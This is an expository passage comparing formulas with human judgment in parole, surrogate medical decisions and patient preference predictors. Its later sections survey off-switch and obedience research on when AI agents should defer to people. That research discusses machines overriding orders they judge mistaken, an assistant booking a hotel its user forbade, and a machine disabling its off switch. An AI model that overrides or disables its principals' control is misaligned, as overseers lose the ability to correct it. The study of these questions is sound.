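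Collecting ratings takes time, and adding more of them can make a prediction less accurate. Suppose one cue has a validity of .50, another has a validity of .10, and the two correlate at .50. Adding them with equal weight gives a validity of about .35, which is lower than that of the first cue alone. A ward that wants nurses to fill in a form on every shift should therefore drop any item that doesn't improve its predictions.

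People may also rate differently once a rule makes the decision. Meijer and colleagues note that professionals find it hard to follow a rule without being tempted to alter the result. A prison psychologist who wants a man kept in prison could rate his hostility five instead of four. If she added a point for everyone, the parole board could correct for it by moving the cutoff. But if she does it only for the men she distrusts, she is again making the decision herself, and less openly than if she overrode the rule, because an override would leave a record.

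The board can check for this by looking for an unusual number of men just over the cutoff, and by having a second psychologist rate a sample of the same men without knowing their totals. Giving the first psychologist's overall opinion a small, visible weight might reduce the temptation, since Meijer and colleagues say it increases people's sense of control. Einhorn's pathologists had no such temptation, because no patient's treatment depended on their ratings. A board that builds its formula from ratings made under those conditions should test it again once prisoners' release depends on the ratings.

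## Do the findings extend to judgments about what people want?

Einhorn compared the pathologists with a formula by checking both against how long the patients lived. Every such comparison needs an outcome that researchers choose beforehand and can look up later. Grove and Meehl include this limit in their general claim that a best formal procedure exists for inferring any "prespecified predictand", meaning any outcome someone has already chosen.

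People also have to judge what someone wants. If a woman would rather die at home than spend another month in hospital, no later event can prove her wrong about that the way an early death proves a pathologist's prognosis too optimistic. Her own judgment may be the only criterion for what she wants.

Suppose an unconscious man's kidneys are failing. A formula may predict one outcome, how long he would live on dialysis, better than his doctor can. Whether he would choose dialysis if he could speak is a question about his preference, and a prediction of his choice can be right or wrong even though nobody can ask him now. Records of earlier patients cannot settle whether his past wishes should count for more than his present comfort or another year of life, because that is a question about what makes a result good.

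Researchers have studied predictions of what people want much less than predictions of outcomes. But the studies of preferences are a demanding test of the argument for deferring to the person on the spot, because the person making the prediction has often known the patient for decades.

### Speaking for a patient who can't

Most US states tell doctors to turn to a relative when a patient can't decide and hasn't named anyone to do so. This surrogate is supposed to make the decision the patient would have made. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) summarises a 2006 review of how well surrogates do this, covering 16 studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The patients read about imagined illnesses, such as a stroke that left them in a coma and on a breathing machine, and said which treatments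 they would want. Their surrogates, answering separately, predicted those choices correctly about 68% of the time. Surrogates the patients picked were no more accurate than those assigned by law, and in several studies doctors were less accurate than surrogates.

According to Shalowitz and colleagues, talking about the patient's wishes beforehand did not help either. The evidence looks more mixed in *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, which lists a 1994 study where surrogates who had discussed treatment with the patient were considerably more accurate. Median agreement in that review was 71%, ranging from 33% to 100%.

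Shalowitz and colleagues then tried a rule that used no information about the individual patient. Surveys had found that most Americans want life-saving treatment if it offers some chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards. The rule predicted that every patient would accept treatment if that chance was at least 1% and refuse it otherwise. In the scenarios where a comparison was possible, the rule correctly predicted 78.5% of the patients' choices, about as many as the surrogates did (78.4%). Both figures are higher than 68%, probably because these scenarios were easier.

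Many of a surrogate's correct predictions may require no knowledge of the patient. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, surrogates matched patients' choices in four stroke scenarios 76.5% of the time. One scenario offered a clot-dissolving drug, and surrogates were right about 96% of the patients. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, so predicting "yes" for everyone would have been right 97.5% of the time. Surrogates identified only one of the five patients who would have refused it. When the choice was between the drug and a procedure to remove the clot, 19 patients wanted the procedure and surrogates identified two of them. Kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, ranged from −.02 to .18.

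Surrogates may rely partly on their own values. *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (Psychiatric News, 2026) describes a study in which surrogates' own views about life with dementia seemed to influence whether they recommended life-sustaining treatment.

Houts, Smucker and colleagues (2002), in *Predicting Elderly Outpatients' Life-Sustaining Treatment Preferences over Time*, tested a rule that predicted each patient would want what most of the patients in the study wanted. Healthy outpatients aged 65 or over considered four treatments in each of nine imagined illnesses, three times over two years, and their surrogates did the same. The rule predicted patients' wishes more accurately than the surrogates did, and adding facts such as age and gender did not change that. But the rule needed updating. It initially covered 27 combinations of treatment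 and illness, and after two years four of these no longer qualified and five others did. Every change in the majority's preference was towards refusing treatment.

### Predictors built on one person's data

The bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a more refined rule, a "patient preference predictor" that would relate survey answers about treatment to people's demographic details. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) reports the first working version, built from a survey of 1,811 people in Switzerland. One of its three models uses demographic facts, another uses facts likely to be in a medical record, and the third uses more information about the person's preferences. All three predicted whether someone would want resuscitation better than that person's partner did, and the best was right 70.6% of the time. That may be only a little better than predicting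 the majority's choice for everyone, depending on how divided the participants were.

Unlike Allport, some critics accept that a prediction based on a patient's age and religion may be accurate. They object that predicting from those facts fails to respect him as an individual.

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, defend a proposal meant to answer this objection. They would further train a large language model on a patient's emails, health records or answers to questionnaires, then ask it what the patient would choose. They had not finished a prototype when they wrote, but they point to a study in which language models simulated 1,052 people after interviewing each for two hours. The simulations reproduced people's survey answers about 85% as well as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later.

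Earp and colleagues say that accuracy of about 85% on treatment choices would be much better than most surrogates achieve. But the 85% in that study is the share of people's answers that the simulations matched, divided by the share that people themselves repeated when asked again. If people repeated 80% of their answers, the simulations would have matched .85 × .80, or 68%, of people's answers. Surrogates also predict 68% correctly, although on different questions.

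Critics also doubt that the patient's data would help. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* makes this case against such predictors. A family doesn't need a model to understand an email in which the patient says he would refuse a ventilator, and a thousand emails about football may reveal nothing about ventilators. Researchers could test the second claim by checking whether the emails improve on a prediction from demographic facts alone. *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, by Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, notes that language models had predicted average patient choices with about 70% accuracy in earlier work, but that it was unclear whether they could predict how one patient differs from another.

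### What counts as the patient's real wish?

These studies all took a person's answer to an imagined situation as the truth. It is hard to find a better standard because, as Earp and colleagues explain, a patient who dies can't confirm what he wanted, and one who recovers may give a different answer from the one he would have given before he fell ill.

Even answers to imagined situations change. *Elderly people's decisions about end-of-life medical treatment may change over time* describes a study that asked people twice whether certain conditions would be worse than death. For four of the five most severe conditions, including coma, between a quarter and a third of those who first said "worse" later said "better". Such changes limit how accurate any formula can be, and they may also explain some of the surrogates' apparent errors. A wife who predicts that her husband would refuse a ventilator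 could contradict the answer he gave in March and still match the one he would give in September.

Earp and colleagues also prefer that a predictor aim for the choice that best fits the patient's values, rather than the one he would actually make. If a man refused injections only because of a morbid fear of needles, they don't think doctors should withhold intravenous drugs from him once he is unconscious. Yet they propose to test predictors against the choices people say they would make. A model that correctly predicted this man's refusal would pass the test, but Earp and colleagues would consider its answer wrong at the bedside. To score the model against his values instead, someone would first have to decide which of his choices reflected them.

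### Jokes and speed dates

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by testing predictions of people's immediate reactions to something trivial. In *Making sense of recommendations*, Yeomans, Shah and colleagues compared people with a recommender system, software that suggests films or products, at predicting which jokes someone would find funny. *It's No Joke*, an account of the research, describes 75 pairs of people, including spouses and close friends, and 33 jokes. The software predicted the person's own opinion of each joke better than strangers, friends or family did, but people were still reluctant to rely on it.

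In *The Surprising Power of Neighborly Advice* (2009), the psychologist Daniel Gilbert and colleagues tested how well people predict their own feelings. Women students predicted how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date. Some had information about the man, while others had only another woman student's rating of how much she had enjoyed meeting him. Those who had only the rating predicted more accurately. A second experiment, about how students would feel when a peer evaluated them, had the same result. Participants in both experiments wrongly believed that information about the event itself would have been more useful.

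The other student's rating probably helped for much the same reason as the rule about Americans and life-saving treatment, which is that people's reactions are more alike than they expect. But in both experiments, the criterion was how participants said they felt afterwards. The researchers accepted what participants said about how much they had enjoyed a date, even though participants could be wrong when predicting it.

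### Does a better prediction give anyone the right to decide?

Suppose a waiter predicts a regular customer's order correctly 95% of the time. The customer might be glad if the kitchen started cooking early, but he would be right to object if the waiter refused to bring him anything but the predicted dish. He is deciding what to eat, not forecasting it, so an unexpected order isn't a mistake for the waiter to correct.

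The same applies to a patient who can speak. If a model predicts that he will accept dialysis and he refuses, the model is wrong. Even when someone is likely to misjudge what she will enjoy, as in the speed-dating experiment, that is a reason to tell her what other people thought, but not a reason to choose her dates for her.

This argument supports the authority of the person whose life is affected, not of the professional who makes decisions about him. A patient's right to refuse dialysis doesn't entitle his doctor to predict by intuition whether it will work. Similarly, a parole board that ignores its actuarial table gives a prisoner no more control over his life than one that follows it.

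An unconscious patient can exercise this authority only through choices he made earlier, including a choice about who should decide for him. A man might want his wife to decide even if a computer would predict his wishes better, perhaps because she will have to live with the result. Shalowitz and colleagues suggest that people could state in advance whether they want a surrogate or a predictor to decide. But many people never write such instructions, so hospitals would still need a default.

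*Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had made decisions for patients as surrogates. Of these, 21 liked the idea of a predictor, but a major theme was that surrogates, rather than the patient's preferences, should determine how the decision is made. The other five said they would not use a predictor because they had decided according to what was best for the patient. A more accurate predictor would not address their objection, because they weren't trying to predict the patient's wishes.

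Another argument for keeping people in charge is that someone should be accountable for the decision. A family can ask a doctor for her reasons and complain if they are bad. Sim, Quek and Foong (2025), in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, asked 15 people to train an AI agent to represent their wishes about future care. They found 86.7% agreement with the agent, but concluded that designers must address accountability and oversight. Earp and colleagues would leave relatives and clinicians responsible for the final decision and treat a model's output as one more piece of evidence. They acknowledge a worry that families facing a painful choice may struggle to resist a direct numerical answer.

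Accountability is not a good reason to prefer intuition to a published formula, however. A prisoner can check the facts behind his score, but he has nothing to check if a board member votes against him because of a feeling she can't explain. Outsiders can count how often the formula has been wrong, and the board can take responsibility for adopting it, as it does for any other policy.

Human decisions may also have benefits that nobody records. Choosing a treatment might help a family come to terms with what has happened, or it might be an unwanted burden. Shalowitz and colleagues say that the few studies of this don't show which is more common. In other settings, people may feel that they have been treated better if a professional has listened to them and thought about their case.

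Grove and Meehl discuss a strong version of this objection, that using statistics to make decisions about people is dehumanising. They reply that making the decision and talking to the person are separate parts of the work. A doctor who prescribes penicillin because trials show it works can still be kind to the patient. They also argue that caring about someone means wanting what is good for him, so a practitioner who knowingly uses a less accurate method because it feels warmer is using the patient to satisfy her own feelings. They call it "unethical" to use the less efficient method in such important matters.

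Dawes made a similar argument about university admissions. When a rejected applicant complained that the professors couldn't know what she was like without interviewing her, he agreed that they couldn't, but said they wouldn't have known after an interview either.

This reply is convincing when everyone agrees on what to predict, because an avoidable error then harms someone, and the professional's good intentions don't reduce the harm. Suppose surrogates are right in 68% of 1,000 treatment decisions, and a predictor is right in 75%. With the predictor, 70 more decisions would match what the patient wanted. A hospital that kept the surrogates in charge for the families' sake would have to explain why the benefit to families justified those 70 extra errors. It might have a good explanation, especially if patients had said they wanted their families to decide. But it couldn't use hit rates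 to weigh the benefit to families against the benefit to patients. Hit rates also count giving unwanted treatment and withholding wanted treatment as equally bad, though many patients would consider one worse than the other.

### Choosing a criterion for parole

Before anyone can fit a formula, someone has to choose what it should predict, and that choice is a judgment about values. Suppose a parole board has one place left on a supervision programme and must choose between two men, a 22-year-old car thief and a 45-year-old convicted of assault. The figures below are invented, but assume they are perfectly accurate.

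| What the formula predicts | Car thief, 22 | Man convicted of assault, 45 | Lower risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any breach of parole, including missed appointments | 60% | 30% | Older man |
| Any new arrest | 45% | 15% | Older man |
| New arrest for violence | 3% | 8% | Younger man |

The board would choose the older man if it wanted to prevent arrests in general and the younger man if it wanted to prevent violence. It could instead give each kind of arrest a weight. If each man is arrested at most once and a violent offence is w times as bad as any other, the expected harm is .42 + .03w for the younger man and .07 + .08w for the older one. The two are equal when w is 7, so the board should choose the younger man if it thinks a violent offence is more than seven times as bad. The board can get the percentages from the records of earlier parolees, but not the value of w.

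Recht's point that the choice of score determines the best procedure therefore also applies to the choice of criterion. Even the choice between predicting arrests and predicting crimes matters. If police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily, a man who lives there may be more likely to be arrested than a man elsewhere who behaves the same way, and a formula that predicts arrests will rate the first man as the greater risk.

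Board members who judge each case for themselves still make this choice. One member may be thinking mainly about stolen cars and another about assaults, so a prisoner's release could depend on who hears his case. If the members have to agree on a criterion first, they can argue about it openly and then apply it to everyone. Neither statisticians nor psychologists who are good at predicting violence have special authority to choose the criterion.

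A person on the spot may still notice that the agreed criterion doesn't fit a particular case. Suppose the older man is dying of cancer and wants to spend his last weeks with his daughter. Unlike a broken leg, his illness gives the board no reason to doubt the formula's prediction, but it is a reason to release him that the formula leaves out and the board would want to consider. The board then has to decide how much the prediction should matter. A prison psychologist who raises the man's illness isn't making a forecast, so the board can't use her past accuracy to decide whether to listen to her. It has to judge the reason on its merits, and if it accepts that reason, it should give it the same weight for the next dying prisoner.

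## When is it better to defer than to ask and then decide?

A parole board can treat its psychologist's opinion as evidence, or it can let her decide. Computer scientists have studied the same choice for machines that act on a person's behalf. Such a machine could ask that person about a proposed action and then decide, or it could do whatever the person says. This research consists mostly of proofs and simulations, not records of real decisions, but it shows what the case for deference assumes.

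### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) considers a machine that is designed to do what is best for a person but does not know exactly what she wants. The machine can take an action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for her to either approve it or switch the machine off. The action is worth some amount U to her, which may be negative, and switching off is worth zero. She knows U, but the machine has only a probability for each possible value.

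If a person always approves good actions and vetoes bad ones, a machine loses nothing by waiting for her decision and may avoid a mistake. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) uses an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. A software assistant called Rob could book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the hotel's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, so booking it at once is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks and does as she says, there is a 60% chance that she approves, and the hotel is then worth 30 on average. Deferring is therefore worth 0.6 × 30, or 18.

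Deferring is worth 8 more than booking at once because Alice prevents the bad bookings, which have a 40% chance of happening and an average loss of 20. Deferring is still better if Rob is 90% sure that she would like the hotel. For example, if the hotel's value to her ranges from −10 to 90, booking at once is worth 40 and deferring is worth 40.5.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if a person always chooses well, deferring to her is never worse than acting alone, whatever probabilities the machine initially assigns to the possible values of U, the action's value to her. Her veto is valuable because it depends on U. If lightning switched the machine off at random, the machine would gain nothing by leaving itself exposed to the lightning.

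They compare this result to a theorem the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967, that free information never lowers the expected value of a choice made rationally on it. The theorem holds because someone who learns a fact can still do what she would have done without it, so she changes her choice only when she expects to gain. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, points out that Frank Ramsey had anticipated the result in an unpublished note and Hosiasson in a 1931 paper. Neth adds that the theorem doesn't cover agents that give extra weight to the worst case or aren't sure they will update their probabilities correctly, and that such agents may prefer not to learn.

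A machine that defers cannot ignore the answer it gets. This makes no difference if the answer is always right, but Neth points out that learning and deferring are no longer equivalent when the answer can mislead. Suppose Rob is 90% sure about the hotel but sometimes mishears Alice's yes as no, or her no as yes. With the numbers above, booking immediately is better than obeying if Rob mishears more than about 1.2% of her answers.

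### Acting, asking and deferring compared

Suppose an action is worth either +10 or −10 to a person, and doing nothing is worth 0. The machine gives the action a .9 probability of being good. The person misjudges 20% of good actions and 20% of bad ones.

If the machine acts alone, the expected value is .9 × 10 − .1 × 10, or 8. If it defers, the action goes ahead when it is good and she approves, or when it is bad and she approves by mistake. The expected value is then .9 × .8 × 10 − .1 × .2 × 10, or 7. In 100 such cases she would stop 8 of the 10 bad actions but also 18 of the 90 good ones.

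The machine could also ask her and then decide for itself. She would object in 26 of the 100 cases, and in 18 of those the action would be good. Even after an objection, the action has a 69% chance of being good, so the machine should go ahead. It would also go ahead if she approved. Her answer is informative but doesn't change the machine's decision, so asking is worth 8, the same as acting alone.

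These figures assume that the machine's .9 is correct. Suppose instead that only half of such actions are good, but the machine still gives each a .9 probability of being good. Acting alone is then worth 0, and so is asking, because the machine still overrules every objection. Deferring is worth .5 × .8 × 10 − .5 × .2 × 10, or 3.

More generally, if t is the true chance that the action is good and e is the person's error rate, acting alone is worth 10(2t − 1) and deferring is worth 10(t − e). Deferring is better when t is below 1 − e, that is, when the person's verdicts are right more often than the machine's proposals are good.

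| True chance the action is good | Act alone | Ask, then decide, still believing .9 | Defer | Ask, then decide, knowing the true chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| .9 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| .8 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| .7 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| .5 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

In every row, a machine that used the true probability would do at least as well by asking and then deciding as by deferring. Deferring does better only when the machine is wrongly confident.

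Any doubt that someone can put a number on belongs in the machine's estimate, so it isn't a separate reason to defer. Suppose the estimate is .9, but there is a 25% chance that the true figure is .5. Acting and deferring are then equally good, but a machine that took this possibility into account would have put the probability at .8 to begin with. The veto protects against errors that the estimate leaves out.

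Deferring and asking are also equally good when a bad action would do much more harm than a good one would do good. If a bad action does 100 units of harm instead of 10, the machine with the .9 estimate should obey any objection, and both options are worth 5.2. A machine that was 99.9% sure the action was good would still overrule her. If the true chance were still .9, it would lose an average of 1 per action.

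### People who make mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which should not offer the child an off switch. To study less extreme cases, they assume that the person is more likely to make a mistake when little is at stake, and that the machine's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The gain from deferring is then

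Δ = σ²·E[π′] − |μ|·Pr(C)

Pr(C) is the chance that she reverses the machine's best guess, and π′ measures how much her chance of approving rises as the action gets slightly better. The first term is what the machine gains because her reversals are not random, and it grows with the machine's uncertainty, σ². The second is what the machine would lose if they were random. In the car example, σ² is small because the machine has little uncertainty about where to go, and π′ is small because the toddler can't judge its driving.

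In the simulations, the machine was most useful when its uncertainty matched the information it actually had. More uncertainty gave it a stronger reason to wait for approval but made it less useful to the person, so designers can't solve the problem by making the machine as unsure as possible.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) extends the calculation to any set of beliefs and lets the person be better at judging good actions than bad ones, or the reverse. In the worked example, the value of deferring rises to 8.05, slightly better than acting alone, if the person vetoes only 5% of the good actions and half of the bad ones. As with overrides, false alarms matter a great deal when most proposals are good.

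Her reliability may also depend on how convincing the machine's mistakes are. If only half of the actions are good, and she still approves 80% of the good ones but also approves half of the bad ones, deferring is worth 1.5 instead of 3.

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) studies machines that have to learn what a person wants before acting. In one example, a machine learns how much butter someone likes in a risotto from her choices between pairs of recipes. Each of 1,000 simulations used 30 such choices, some of them mistaken. Machines that kept only a single best guess about the person's tastes never deferred to her, while those that also estimated their uncertainty sometimes did.

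Benavoli and colleagues conclude that designers should avoid models with no measure of uncertainty. That seems right, but it isn't enough. The machine in the worked example has such a measure, and it is badly wrong when the true chance is .5. The simulated machines also started with correct assumptions about the range of possible tastes, which the researchers admit is unlikely outside a simulation.

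### Obeying orders or working out what someone wants

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a machine that follows every order with one that uses a person's orders to work out her preferences. The person cares about some features of an action more than others, but sometimes orders the wrong action. The second machine uses all her orders so far to estimate how much each feature matters to her. It then takes the action that best fits that estimate, even if she has just ordered a different one.

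If this machine's model of the person giving it orders is correct, the best version of the machine does at least as well on average in every round as one that always obeys. It should obey every order only if she never makes a mistake. Goldberg's models of his psychologists outperformed the psychologists for much the same reason. The more mistakes the person makes, the more the machine can improve on obedience in the long run, but the longer it takes to learn her preferences.

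The advantage can disappear if the machine's model is wrong. Milli and colleagues ran simulations in which the model left out some features the person cared about. The machine then disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that always followed orders. Adding irrelevant features was much less harmful. The machine became more obedient than it needed to be, but it still eventually outperformed the one that always followed orders.

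A model that lacks a relevant feature can fail in the same way as a formula that omits a broken leg. Suppose a woman tells her assistant not to book a hotel because her former husband works there. If the assistant's model covers only price, location and comfort, her order looks like a mistake, and the assistant may book the hotel anyway.

Milli and colleagues also tested a way for the machine to detect features missing from its model. The machine obeys for the first ten rounds and checks how often preferences estimated from a single order would have led it to take the action the person ordered. If the model is complete, the two actions should nearly always match, so the machine keeps obeying if they don't. In the simulations, this machine did better than the one without the check when features were missing, and equally well when none were. Milli and colleagues conclude that machines should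 eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience for now. The check depends on the person making mistakes in the way the model assumes, which real people may not do.

### When each side knows something the other does not

The person in the original off-switch game knows everything that matters, whereas experts and formulas usually each have information the other lacks. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a woman wants a machine to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the machine knows whether the code it has found is the older or newer type. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

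| Her system | Older code | Newer code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the machine always defers, the best she can do is allow the code on version 2.0 and block it on version 1.0, which is worth 1 on average. They do better, averaging 1.75, if the machine runs older code without asking and defers only when the code is newer. But if she can tell the machine which version she has, the machine can run the code only when it is compatible, and the average rises to 2.

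Garber and colleagues prove that a machine never needs to defer to a person who can tell it everything she has observed. Likewise, a machine that can tell her everything it has observed can always leave the decision to her. Both results assume that the person and the machine have the same goal and choose perfectly.

Tacit knowledge can be a reason to defer because whatever a person can't put into words is also likely to be missing from the machine's model. The machine may then underestimate how much her objection should count, as in the simulations with missing features. If the machine's estimate is correct, it does no worse by treating her answer as evidence than by deferring, even when she says only yes or no, as in the worked example.

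Giving the person more information can also make the machine defer less. In another version of the file example, she at first sees only part of her system's version number, and the machine's best policy is always to defer. Once she sees the whole number, the machine does better by running one type of code without asking and deferring only for the other. She can then infer which type of code it has when it defers.

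*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) models a situation closer to that of a doctor using an AI system. Only the person knows what she wants, and only the machine has the information about how good its proposal is. The machine chooses whether to defer, and the person chooses whether to override it.

The machine also has less incentive to defer if it can learn what the person wants another way, as a preference predictor might from a patient's emails. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that such a machine might disable its off switch, gather the information and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats the lack of another source as a condition for deference, along with calibrated uncertainty in the machine and sufficient rationality in the person.

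### A planner who could choose for everyone

Economists study a similar problem when a government could restrict people's choices for their own good. *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (Manski and Sheshinski, 2023) compares a planner who requires one option for everyone with one who lets people choose. The people want what is best for them but don't always pick it. If their choices are unrelated to what suits them, requiring the best single option is at least as good as letting them choose.

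Suppose treatment A is right for 60% of patients and treatment B is right for the rest. A planner who requires A for everyone gives 60% the right treatment. If patients choose for themselves, and some always choose correctly while the others toss a coin, free choice does better as long as more than 20% always choose correctly. In other words, free choice is better as long as fewer than 40% of all patients choose wrongly. This is the same comparison as in the worked example, with the planner in place of the machine.

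Manski and Sheshinski apply this to medical guidelines. One American guideline for breast cancer recommends more than routine screening once a woman's predicted five-year risk reaches 1.7%. The tool that predicts the risk uses the number of her close relatives with breast cancer, but not how old they were when they developed it. A doctor who asks about their ages may therefore make a better choice than the guideline, even if she is bad at estimating probabilities. If she puts a woman's risk at 6% when it is 3%, she still recommends the right care, because both figures are above 1.7%.

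They accept that psychologists have cast doubt on clinicians' predictions, but deny that this justifies requiring doctors to follow guidelines. They object, fairly, that psychologists have compared predictions of illness, not decisions that also take account of what the patient wants. They also argue that most studies tested yes-or-no forecasts, which reveal little about the probabilities behind them. This is less persuasive, because the model did better in the few prognosis studies that compared its probabilities with doctors' own.

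Manski and Sheshinski add that economists should treat the planner as fallible too. A planner's mistake can do more damage than one doctor's, because a guideline with the wrong threshold leads to the wrong care for every woman whose risk falls between that threshold and the right one.

### Checked formulas and untested models

The argument for deference assumes that the person chooses well, and the research on clinical and actuarial prediction weakens that assumption. Goldberg's typical psychologist was right about 62% of patients. If a person judged a machine's proposals no more reliably than that, and was equally likely to misjudge a good proposal or a bad one, deferring would be better than acting alone only if fewer than 62% of the proposals were good.

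However, those psychologists were diagnosing strangers, so their error rate is a poor guide to how often Alice would be wrong about whether she wants a hotel. People do misjudge their own tastes, though, as in the speed-dating experiment.

The research does not address the other premise, that the machine's estimate may be wrong in ways it can't detect. The formulas that did well had been checked against outcomes, so a hospital with patients like Goldberg's would know roughly how much to trust his rule. With an untested model, users have only the model's own estimate. If it assigns each of its proposals a 90% chance of being good, they can't yet tell whether they are in the top row of the table or the bottom one.

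A small number of recorded outcomes can rule out a very unreliable model. If only half of the model's proposals were good, there would be less than a 1% chance of finding 16 or more good ones among the first 20. It would take roughly 100 cases to tell whether 90% or 75% of its proposals are good. But the record applies only to similar cases, and the model can still go wrong when conditions change, as the Illinois parole table did.

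Deferring also brings back the selective labels problem, because nobody finds out whether the vetoed actions would have been good. A hospital can avoid this when the outcome will become known whatever the staff decide. For instance, it could have doctors and a new model predict which patients will test positive for an infection, without showing the doctors the model's predictions, and compare both sets of predictions with the laboratory results. A model that predicts what a patient wants is harder to check, because no laboratory test can show whether it is right.
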